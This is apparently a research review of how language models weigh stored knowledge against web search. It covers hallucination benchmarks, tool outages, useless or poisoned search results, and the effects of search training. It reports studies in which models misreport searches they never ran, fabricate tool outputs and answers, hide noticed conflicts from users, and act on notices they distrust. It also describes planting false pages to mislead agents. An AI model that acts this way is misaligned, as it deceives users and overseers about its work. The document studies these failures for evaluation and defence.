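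Penalties also have a weakness, because a model can avoid them by never answering. Jackson and colleagues calculated that a model declining every question would score 0 on their index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Similarly, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has since reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the older version of the test, at 1%. A rate that low means the model almost never guesses, but it isn't evidence that the model knows much.

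### The leading models know more than they did

In November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, both at 39%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53% in February 2026, Claude Fable 5 about 65% by the summer, and Fable 5.1 67% in September. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). That score comes from a revised test with 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' net scores, so it probably doesn't explain the rise.

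Other explanations for the trend are possible but look weak:

- **Newer training data.** Later models could do better just because they have read more recent documents. But fewer than 2% of the original questions first became answerable in 2025.
- **Training on the test.** Artificial Analysis has published a tenth of the original questions, and developers could have trained on them. Across 86 models, however, scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.
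- **More reasoning.** Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts they have stored. Yet Fable 5.2 scored 77% at high effort and 79% at the maximum, a small difference beside the gains between models.
- **Help from another model.** Anthropic's safety system can pass a question to an older Claude model. This happened on 9% of the questions for Fable 5, so a small part of its score belongs to Claude Opus 4.8.

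These checks don't show whether the newer models store more facts or recall them better, but either would be evidence against a general decline in parametric knowledge. The test can't rule out a decline on particular subjects. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes questions that could help detect one. Each answer appears in Wikipedia, which a model has very likely read in pretraining, and each fact is either permanent or tied to a stated date. If a new model missed such questions that its predecessor answered correctly, lost or unused knowledge would be a more plausible explanation than missing training data.

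Size seems to be one reason for the rise. Among models whose weights are public, larger ones tend to be more accurate on AA-Omniscience. In its June review of Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) said the model's high accuracy suggests it could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Artificial Analysis (2025) also cites Elon Musk as saying that Grok 4, which shared the lead in November 2025, had 3 trillion parameters. But Anthropic has not confirmed Fable 5's size, so this explanation remains a guess for Fable 5, which matters more here than Grok 4.

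Guessing has changed much less regularly. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 92%, and that its successor had a rate of 51% and answered four percentage points more of the questions correctly. Google's models changed most, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and then to 4% for two Gemini 4 models on the revised test. Whatever their accuracy, those two models answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. However, models that guess so rarely may also withhold correct answers. A tester could check this by requiring an answer to every question and counting how many of the newly supplied answers were correct.

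### Instructions to search

A model can also search more because someone has told it to. The company running a chat product usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In versions from 2025, it gave Claude a date after which its knowledge was unreliable and told it, for later events, to search the web or suggest that the user turn search on.

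Such an instruction does not change the model's weights. A company can rewrite it quickly, and a developer who uses the same model without it may see different behaviour, whereas behaviour learned in training persists after the instruction is removed. OpenAI similarly said, when describing its efforts to make models flatter users less, that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than post-training does.

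To separate the effect of search instructions from that of training, a tester can give one model the same questions and search tool with and without the instructions. If the extra searches disappear without the instructions, the instructions caused them, but if they remain, training is the more likely cause. AA-Omniscience controls for instructions more simply, by giving every model the same prompt. The large differences in abstention between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra therefore come from the models rather than from the wording of a chat product's system prompt. However, the shared prompt explicitly invites models to decline, so they may guess more often when a user asks a question without that invitation.

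### The ambition of a small model with tools

Some prominent developers have hoped for a model that is built to look things up. In June 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a race to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" (quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*). Around the same time, according to Windows Central, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the ideal system would be a very small model with superhuman reasoning, room for a trillion tokens of context and access to every tool imaginable. He added that OpenAI was not about to ship such a model.

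The argument for such a model is mainly its lower cost. Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, argues that giving a model a short summary from a search is several orders of magnitude cheaper than using a model large enough to know the facts already. A model that fits on a phone could run almost continuously for very little money.

Some existing models support the idea that reasoning can be separated from factual knowledge. Jackson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did well on a broad index of capability but was only about as accurate on their factual questions as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which scored 16%. Llama 3.1 405B, an older and larger model from Meta, had weaker general ability but answered factual questions more reliably. Still, gpt-oss-120b is many times larger than the model Karpathy had in mind, so it doesn't show how far reasoning and knowledge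 can be separated.

Goedecke acknowledges the main doubt, which is whether good reasoning requires a lot of background knowledge. Searching certainly requires some, because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a request before it can write a good query. A model that misreads an acronym may retrieve accurate pages about the wrong subject, much as Co-LMLM did with the film *The Photo*.

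In a 2024 post quoted by Willison, Karpathy argued that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller. He reasoned that ordinary training text mixes examples of thinking with facts, and that developers need large models to rewrite it into better training material. On this view, a model like Fable 5.2 could help produce a small successor that knows much less. The growth of the largest models therefore does not rule out a later move to smaller models that store less knowledge. The closed-book scores show only that the leading developers have not yet given up stored knowledge in their strongest models.

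## What happens when search is missing or finds nothing useful?

Most search failures differ from a closed-book test, where it is clear from the start that the model must answer from memory. The model calls its search tool, gets back an error or irrelevant text, and then has to decide whether to answer from memory, keep searching or give up.

The right response depends on why search didn't help. If search is down and a user asks for Einstein's birth year, the model should say that the search failed and answer 1879 anyway. If search works but returns pages about violin makers, the model should still answer 1879, but it gets no error message to show that the pages are useless. If a user asks who won the 2030 World Cup, no page can have the answer yet, so the model should stop searching and decline to answer.

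### When the tool is down

Few researchers have tested what a model does when web search is down. In the most direct test, OpenAI gives a model questions that require browsing and makes every call to the browsing tool return an error. A response counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by reporting a search result it never received. The deception rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded in training for admitting such failures. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports rates of 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2.

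These rates measure honesty rather than helpfulness, so a model that reports the broken browser and stops scores as well as one that reports it and then gives the right answer from memory. Models may also be less honest under other conditions. In a related test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. When the prompt also required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. Software that calls a model often requires a fixed format, so models could also make up answers there during a search outage.

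Tests of other tools are more common. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on 500 prompts that require tools the model doesn't have, such as a database or a way to run code. Mythos Preview avoided inventing a result on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote a fake tool call and its fake output.

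In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools in 2,100 runs. They tested four agents (models that act through tools over many steps) on work with files, databases and a local web server. The agents reached the right answer in 45.6% of runs, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and fabricated an answer, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact, in 17.3%. After a timeout, which a retry fixed half the time, they were right in 60.0% of runs and fabricated an answer in 14.7%.

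To find out which failures lead to fabrication, the researchers broke the same call in three ways:

- an explicit refusal led to fabrication in 16.0% of runs
- an empty result led to it in 19.8%
- incomplete data led to it in 35.2%

In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. A model can see from an error message that something is wrong, but a shortened table looks like any other table. Telling agents never to invent data reduced fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not reduce it when data was incomplete, because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

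Repeated attempts are a smaller problem. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports another fault test, in which agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. That wastes time, but Kaynar and colleagues found that when agents retried a visibly failing call this many times, they fabricated an answer in only 7.0% of runs.

Reasoning before acting seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, fabrication rose by 8.3 percentage points. But *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which covers 1,920 trials, reports that reasoning versions of models noticed faults less often than ordinary ones. That paper compares separately trained models, so something other than the reasoning could explain the difference.

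A model can sometimes complete a task from memory when its tools fail. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, imitated faults that users had reported in public software projects. Average task scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss kept no larger share of its score than the 20-billion version. The loss was 97% on a task that needed live data about games but only 19% on unit conversion. In one run, the larger model did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Memory probably explains only part of the smaller loss, since a short task also makes fewer calls that can fail.

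Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, note that most evaluations of agents assume every tool works. The fault tests of 2026 have begun to correct this, but they mostly require data that no model could have memorised, such as the contents of a private file, so they can't show whether search training makes a model worse at falling back on what it knows. Kumar and colleagues came closer to testing this when they ran CARL without tools, and they found little loss of general ability. QueryLM gives more cause for concern, since after search-heavy fine-tuning it answered only 5.0% of factual questions without search. No one seems to have tested a search-trained model in long offline use, for example on a phone with no connection.

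### When the results are useless

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes an experiment in which search worked normally but could never find the answer. The questions came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a labelled collection of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported a correct answer. They left the irrelevant ones and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. Six recent models then answered the questions both with no tools and with search over the remaining documents.

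Each model made four attempts per question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. On average, the six models solved 26.1% of questions without tools and 6.2% with the useless search, and every model did worse with the useless search. MiniMax M2.5 fell furthest, from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

The researchers conclude that agents rely too much on memory, guessing an answer, searching for confirmation and getting lost when they find none. But the same scores suggest that agents rely on memory too little. An agent that stuck to its remembered answers would have scored about 26% however poor the search was. The models instead abandoned, or never produced, some answers they could have given without searching.

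The search logs support the first reading. For every model examined, more than half of the queries used key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. When a search of the full collection returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) adds some evidence that agents stick with an early idea. When researchers planted a wrong hint in the prompt, the share of answers naming the hinted candidate rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In eight of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that ended with the hinted answer, the page with the right answer appeared in the search results, but only three runs opened it. Still, most runs did not end with the hinted answer, and the wrong idea came from the prompt rather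 than the model's memory.

The fall from 26.1% to 6.2% supports the second reading, and the researchers partly accept it, since they say that useless results can lead agents away from correct answers. But both readings can be true. A model may use its memory to choose what to search for and still be unwilling to give an answer that no page confirms, though only that unwillingness is source dependence.

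The size of the fall is less certain, because the two conditions had different instructions. Without tools, the prompt told models to make their best educated guess when unsure. The default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Guessing pays especially well when one success in four attempts is enough. If a model has the same chance p of being right on every attempt, then

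chance of solving the question = 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

With p at only 7%, this comes to 25%, close to the average without tools. Some of the fall may therefore come from the search prompt discouraging lucky guesses. A fairer test would use the same instructions in both conditions. For the questions a model answered correctly without tools, it would count how often the model later switched to a wrong answer and how often it abstained. The paper doesn't report these counts. It also doesn't test versions of the models from before search training, so it can't show that the training caused the fall.

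The benchmark that gives the paper its name tests the first reading in another way. Its 335 questions depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days, and every model answered fewer than 2% of them from memory. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, which was 14 to 36 points below their scores on the older BrowseComp questions. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new ones. The models' ranking also changed, with GLM 5.1 leading DeepSeek v3.2 by almost 17 points on the old questions but trailing it by almost 4 on the new ones. So memory had contributed a good deal to scores that seemed to measure search ability. Memory is still useful in search, since an agent that already suspects the right answer has an advantage in finding it.

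### The net effect on a small model

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* makes it possible to weigh the answers that retrieval gains against those it loses. Without any passages, a 7B version of Qwen2.5 answered 18.5% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the study labels those questions "known". Adding passages from an ordinary search raised accuracy on the unknown questions from zero to 8.0%. On the known ones, it caused the 51.2-point loss described earlier. Weighting each change by its share of the questions gives

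net change = (0.815 × 8.0) − (0.185 × 51.2) = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points.

The loss of 51.2 points is probably too high, because a model can get a question right once by luck. Suppose a model always gets 10% of the questions right, gets another 17% right half the time, and never gets the rest. On one run it answers 10 + 8.5 = 18.5% correctly, and all of those count as known. On a second run, still without passages, it repeats the 10% but gets only half of the 8.5%. It misses 4.25 of the 18.5 points, so it seems to have lost 23% of its knowledge although nothing has changed.

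The same luck inflates the gain. In the example, the model also gets right half of the 8.5% that it missed through bad luck the first time, which looks like a gain of 5.2 points on the unknown questions. After weighting, the apparent loss and gain are both 4.25 points and cancel out, so luck doesn't bias the net figure. That figure is accuracy with passages, about 15.6%, minus accuracy without them, 18.5%, and can be computed without sorting the questions into known and unknown.

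We can't tell how much luck inflated the real figures, because the study doesn't include repeated runs, which would show how consistently the model answers. Even if luck played as large a part as in the example, it would explain less than half of the 51.2 points. Luck matters more for anyone hoping to fix the problem by searching only when the model lacks the answer. The figures suggest that choosing perfectly when to search would gain 6.5 points, but some of that gain would be chance.

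The result also depends on a poor search. The corpus held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five passages contained the answer for just 16.3% of the questions. When the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, the net effect became a gain of 4.2 points. The loss doesn't seem to come mainly from the default prompt, which told the model to answer from the context and could have made it ignore what it knew. When the prompt allowed the 3B model to use its own knowledge, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%, compared with 19.5% without passages.

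None of these models had special training in using search results. Search-R1, which starts from a model of the same family and size, scored about 12 points higher with search than from memory in the test by Lin and colleagues. That test used a full copy of Wikipedia and different questions, so training isn't the only difference, but the result shows that a net loss isn't inevitable for 7B models.

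### When no source has the answer

More searching can't help with some questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* tests nine models on 1,188 questions. Half are unanswerable, and the other half are answerable questions matched to them by similar length and subject. The unanswerable ones ask about the future, rest on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), or leave out something essential (whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state).

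With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without it. On the unanswerable questions, abstention fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Abstention included asking for clarification or expressing uncertainty.

Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2% on average and still gained almost 13 points on answerable questions, so search helped most of them much more than it hurt. More worryingly, these eight tried to answer nearly half of the unanswerable questions even without search.

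Extra searches shift the balance. When the researchers raised the limit for o4-mini from 0 to 19 rounds of search, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, but its abstention kept getting worse. To compare the cost with the benefit, they compute

tokens per correct response = total cost / number of correct responses,

where a correct response can be a right answer or a proper abstention. The cost of a question is the number of tokens the model writes, plus a quarter of the tokens it reads, plus 500 for each search. Search doubled the average from 382 to 765. For o4-mini-deep-research, a version built for long investigations, the figure was about 38,900. Poor sources raised the cost as well. Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy web collection made correct responses 3.6 times as expensive for six of the models, although their accuracy on answerable questions fell by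 only 1.3 points.

The content of the search results helps explain why models fail to abstain. People seldom write pages about what no one can know. The researchers used a language model to sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that pointed to a problem with the question. Only 13–22% pointed to a problem. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when every document pointed to a problem, and 16–20% of the time when none did.

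These groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from false premises that are easy to spot and that many pages correct. Adding ten artificial documents per question to the corpus, each saying that the question had no answer, had a much smaller effect. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked the documents too low. Putting examples of good abstention in the prompt raised abstention more, from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.8 points.

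Failures to abstain can also build up over a conversation. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered the same test questions at the end of conversations of up to nine turns. After a run of answerable questions, it became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable one. After a run of unanswerable questions, its abstention held steady or improved slightly, so the type of earlier question seems to matter more than the number of turns. The cost per correct response rose with conversation length in every case. The experiment tested one older model, and a product that starts each question in a fresh context would avoid the effect.

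## What happens when the sources are wrong?

When a search returns a false answer, a model often repeats it, even if the model gives the right answer without searching. Nothing in the search results marks the answer as false, so the model has to weigh it against what it already knows.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 models respond to wrong output from three tools: web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. Each tool ran normally, and then the researchers altered only the part of its output that affected the answer.

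### Planting a wrong answer

For web search, the researchers used 418 questions from FreshQA. Some of the answers never change, and others change slowly or quickly. The models wrote their own queries, could search repeatedly and received up to five real results per search. Before a model saw the results, another language model rewrote them to support a wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance.

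The tests used three kinds of wrong answer. When the question was who the German chancellor is, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The misplaced answer was "11", which is the right answer to a different question, and the invented answer was Teslan Fengrave, a made-up person.

Without the search tool, all 14 models named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth in at least two of three attempts. The altered search results named Albert II, a monkey that flew on a rocket in 1949 but never reached orbit. Several models then answered "Albert II". These answers counted towards both the adoption rate and the override rate because the models had named Laika without the tool.

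| Planted answer | Mean adoption rate (%) | Mean override rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Invented | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Misplaced | 12.6 | 6.6 |

Models rejected misplaced answers most often, probably because a number doesn't fit a question about who was chancellor, while an invented name does. For plausible answers, the override rate ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4-nano.

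A model has good reason to accept a new name for the holder of an office that changes hands, but not a new answer to a question about a permanent fact, such as the one about Laika. Adoption followed this pattern, rising from 59.7% on facts that never change to 76.6% on those that change quickly. The override rate was nearly the same for both, at 53.9% and 56.1%, so models that already had the right answer replaced it with the source's answer about as often for permanent facts as for temporary ones.

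The researchers also tested four stronger models on 90 of the questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had override rates of 33.3–40.0%. These figures are rough, since each model answered each question only once with search and once without. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

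Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the planted false answer in 59.3% of the cases where it saw it, compared with 48.9% for Grok 4.6. These rates exclude questions on which the model never saw the false answer, so they don't reflect one advantage of searching less. Grok saw the false answer on every question and Sonnet on only 60% of them, probably in part because Sonnet searched less often. Over all 90 questions, Sonnet gave the false answer to 36% (0.60 × 59.3%) and Grok to 49%.

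The other two tools misled the models less often, with override rates of 26.8% for altered summaries and 33.5% for altered calculations. With calculations, much of the effect came from trust in the tool. Six of the models adopted wrong numbers 40.2% of the time when the code tool supplied them, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers. With search results, it made little difference whether the text came from the tool (75.4%) or the user (77.4%). A model can work out a sum itself, but it can check a page about Laika only against its own memory.

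### Noticing a conflict without warning the user

Models often detect that something is wrong and give the false answer anyway. In search runs where two Qwen models with fully available reasoning adopted a plausible false answer, their reasoning included a conflict 49.9% and 59.3% of the time. With altered calculations, the rates were 87.9% and 96.0%, and in most of those runs the reasoning also included the correct value.

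Answers rarely mention that a source conflicts with the model's own knowledge. Across search and calculation, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated planted content warned the user about it. Muse-Glimmer-30B produced most of those warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%. A model that notices a conflict may conclude that its own memory is out of date, which is reasonable when the question is who leads a government. It is harder to explain why the model would then not mention the conflict to the user.

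Models can also act on false information that they have themselves rated untrustworthy. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 false notices about payments, passwords, changed schedules and similar matters. Each model first rated how credible the notice was, and then a simulated user asked it to do what the notice required. The models acted on between 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the notices they had rated untrustworthy.

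The models acted on notices they distrusted partly because the user told them to. They acted on 67% of these notices when the user asked for the action directly, but on 27% when the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately. Asking the models to rate their trust in a notice also made them more careful. Without that step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average, so a test that includes it will make a model look safer than it is.

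### Why resisting false sources has a cost

A model that follows its sources more closely will accept more errors, and a model that resists them will reject more corrections. Suppose a model's memory is right with probability p and a source is right with probability r, and suppose their errors are independent. When the two disagree,

- the source is right and the memory wrong with probability r(1 − p)
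- the memory is right and the source wrong with probability p(1 − r).

The source is the better bet when the first of these is larger, which simplifies to r > p. The 14 models answered 54.7% of the FreshQA questions correctly without searching. If a source is right 95% of the time, then

0.95 × 0.453 = 0.430 and 0.547 × 0.05 = 0.027,

so in a disagreement the source is about 16 times as likely to be right. But if the question is about Laika and the model's memory is 99% reliable, the figures are 0.0095 and 0.0495, and the memory is about five times as likely to be right.

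Following the source is therefore a good policy in general, but a bad one for well-known facts. A better policy requires the model to estimate how reliable its memory is on each question, and the work on AdaSearch showed that these estimates can be poor. Without good estimates, training can only make the model rely more or less on sources overall.

Models can rely too heavily on either their training or the documents they are given. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that the models of the time tended to stick to what they had learned in training, even when a passage gave a different answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found much more deference to the document. They gave six models 1,294 questions, each with a document in which they had changed the answer by a small or large amount. When a model knew the answer and the document was wrong, it followed the document in 31% to 63%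 of cases, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "over 60%", which is true only of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

Wu and colleagues also tested the opposite case, in which the document was right and the model was wrong. A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test with only false ones. The tradeoff between accepting correct documents and rejecting false ones varied by model. GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted almost the same share of correct documents, 90.3% and 90.1%, but GPT-4o accepted 60.8% of the false ones and Claude Opus only 31.3%.

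Models rejected errors more often when the false value was far from the truth, and when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Wu and colleagues raised accuracy by using those probabilities to help choose between the document and the model's own answer. Yang and colleagues planted plausible errors, which models could not detect by their distance from the truth. This may be one reason why newer models still did so badly.

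### Warnings, instructions and labels

A general warning about misinformation can make a model reject good sources along with bad ones. When Kanaan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash such a warning, its rate of harmful actions on false notices fell from 29% to 7%, but its rate of correct actions on genuine notices fell from 89% to 48%. If 5 in every 100 notices are false, the warning prevents about one harmful action and 39 correct ones. The warning reduced correct actions much less for Gemma-2-27B, from 99% to 92%, while harmful actions fell from 72% to 52%.

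More specific instructions gave modest gains in search. Yang and colleagues tried three of them on six models, measuring adoption with plausible false results and accuracy with correct ones:

| Instruction | Adoption of false answers (%) | Accuracy with correct results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 94.2 |
| Compare results with what you know | 67.6 | 90.9 |
| Verify conflicts with another search | 70.0 | 94.2 |
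| Disclose conflicts to the user | 72.0 | 93.3 |

The researchers favour the instruction to verify because it did not reduce accuracy. It may also work better in practice than in their test, where a second search could only return the same falsehood because they had removed the right answer from every set of results.

Almost all of the accuracy lost under the instruction to compare came from one model, Qwen3-30B. Its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the average for the other five models went from 94.9% to 94.8%. Qwen3-30B also received the planted answer on only 204 questions, down from about 378, so it had probably stopped searching for many of them. The instruction seems to have made it rely on memory, although it answers only 42.3% of these questions correctly without search.

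Labeling the results by reliability had less effect. When every result was labeled "low" and the prompt told the models to consider the label, they still adopted the false answer 70.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% when the label was "high". Without that instruction, the labels had no significant effect.

### Training models to resist

Yang and colleagues retrained three open models in several ways, with little success. For preference training, they paired a response that resisted a false result with one that repeated it. For reward training, they used GRPO to reward right answers, and each question appeared once with correct results and once with altered ones.

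| Model | Measure | Before (%) | Preference training (%) | Reward training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Adoption | 83.1 | 78.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | Accuracy, correct results | 92.8 | 91.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Adoption | 68.8 | 67.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Accuracy, correct results | 94.5 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Adoption | 67.2 | 66.1 | 68.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Accuracy, correct results | 95.5 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

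Preference training lowered adoption in all three models, but only the drop for Qwen3-30B was clearly more than noise. Reward training raised adoption in two of the three, but all its changes were within the margin of error, so this is better read as no improvement than as harm.

The reward may have done so little because GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same question. The model made four attempts at each question. If each attempt independently had an 80% chance of repeating the false answer, all four would fail 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and the model would learn nothing from them. The true figure is probably higher, because attempts at the same question tend to agree.

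Fine-tuning on worked examples had less predictable effects. When the examples contained only correct results, adoption rose by 12.1 points in GPT-OSS-20B and fell by 6.1 in Gemma-4-31B, and both models became less accurate when given correct results. Adding examples of resisting false results did not reliably help. Qwen3-30B had written all the examples, so the other two models were learning from text unlike their own, which may have contributed to their losses.

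These experiments were small, with 327 preference pairs and 452 questions for reward training, and the researchers limit their conclusion to that scale. But Kanaan and colleagues got large effects from a similar amount of data. They fine-tuned two models on 249 genuine notices and 249 false ones, which the models learned to refuse. The rate of harmful actions on 204 real scams and false claims fell from 77.5% to 27.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86.8% to 15.5% for Gemma-2-9B. The rate of legitimate actions fell only from 97.5% to 96.6% for Llama, but it fell to 83.9% for Gemma.

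When the model did not have to rate the notice first, harmful actions fell only to 70.9% for Llama and 43.8% for Gemma. Still, the contrast with search is large. One likely reason is that requests for money or passwords have recognisable features, and a model can safely refuse all of them. A rewritten page about Laika looks like any other page about Laika, so a model has to know the fact to reject the page.

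### How many errors would false results cause?

The harm depends on how often a model searches as well as on its override rate. Take 1,000 questions that a model can answer unaided, and assume that a search would return false results for 5% of them. At the average override rate of 56.4%,

- searching every time produces 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.564 ≈ 28 new errors
- searching on 40% of the questions produces 400 × 0.05 × 0.564 ≈ 11.

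Searching less therefore avoids about 17 errors without making the model better at judging sources. The 40% search rate is realistic, since it is close to CARL's rate of tool use on questions its original model could sometimes answer. With the override rates of the four stronger models, the totals fall to 17–20 errors for constant searching and 7–8 for selective searching.

The benefit could be smaller in practice. A selective model would mostly search when it was unsure, and Wu and colleagues found models easiest to mislead on those questions. The calculation also omits questions that a model can't answer unaided, where searching usually helps. Even so, the calculation shows a drawback that training on a fixed copy of Wikipedia largely hides. If a model learns to search in a corpus that rarely contradicts the answer key, training almost never rewards it for rejecting what it finds.

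Both the 5% and the 56.4% may be too high for everyday use. The 5% is an assumption. The 56.4% comes from an experiment in which the researchers rewrote every set of search results, so searching again only returned more altered results. They removed the right answer wherever they detected it but kept the websites' domain names, so a false claim could appear under the name of a trusted site. On the real web, outdated, mistaken or propagandistic pages usually appear beside correct ones, at least for a well-known fact. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the false value less often, although their overall accuracy also fell.

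### One false page among many true ones

Other pages do not always protect a model from false text. Researchers have studied poisoned corpora, collections into which someone has put false text, since at least 2023. *DRNoise* (2026) reviews this work, including a 2023 study by Pan and colleagues in which misinformation written by language models sharply reduced the accuracy of question-answering systems. Later experiments showed that a few passages, and in some cases a single document, could change an answer. Most of these studies tested a model that read a fixed set of passages. An agent that can keep searching might find the truth, and recent studies test whether it does.

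*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) built four invented worlds with 15,476 articles between them and added one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could search and read without limit. It made an average of 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it. In a small sample from one of the worlds, people using the same search tool scored 93% with the false article and 98% without it.

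*DRNoise* reports similar results for newer models. Its 100 tasks require an agent to work out answers from business records, such as which supplier delivered on time and held a valid certificate. Adding one document that stated a wrong answer lowered the accuracy of four strong models by 66 to 88 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, but its accuracy still fell from 96.3% to 26.0%. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added only true pages that answered a slightly different question, and even these lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average.

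The worlds and records in the first two studies are fictional, so no model could know the answers beforehand, and the results don't measure override. The records also favor the false answer, which one document states outright, while the right answer has to be pieced together from several others. When the researchers replaced half of the true evidence with a report that stated the right answer directly, GPT-5.4 solved 63 of the 100 tasks instead of 12. Many pages state plainly that Laika was the first animal in orbit, so one false page about that should do less damage.

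GPT-5.4 could also reason well enough once it had all the evidence. It solved 91 tasks when given every record at once along with the false document. When it had to search, it found at least one true record every time but stopped early, after 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1. It gave the false answer on 84.0% of the tasks it had previously solved. A general instruction to verify evidence reduced that share to 69.1%, and an instruction to check summaries against records reduced it to 19.8%, but whoever wrote the second instruction already knew what kind of error to expect.

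### Does search training make models easier to mislead?

Training with an outcome-only reward seems to make models slightly easier to mislead and much less likely to abstain. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) compared Search-R1 with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. They used questions that need several linked facts, left the true evidence in Wikipedia, and added as many as eight differently worded copies of one false claim. They then looked at the questions each model had answered correctly before the copies were added.

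Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 48% of those questions with one copy and 66% with eight, four to five points more than the original model. When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the rates with eight copies were 63% and 69% in two runs, compared with 61% for the original model. So most of the weakness was there before search training, though the training added to it. Similarly, QueryLM became easier to mislead than an ordinary model only after search fine-tuning.

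The effect on abstention was much larger. The researchers deleted the evidence for some questions and told the model that it could abstain. The original model abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training with an outcome-only reward, it abstained on between 3% and 14%. This reward creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described.

The false copies worked mainly by making models stop searching sooner. They filled the top results, and Search-R1 went from 2.5 searches per question to 1.9. Copies of a true claim reduced searching by the same amount, so the model was responding to finding an answer, whether true or false. With eight false copies present, three models gave the false answer 25–34% of the time when they reached the true passage and 70–85% of the time when they did not.

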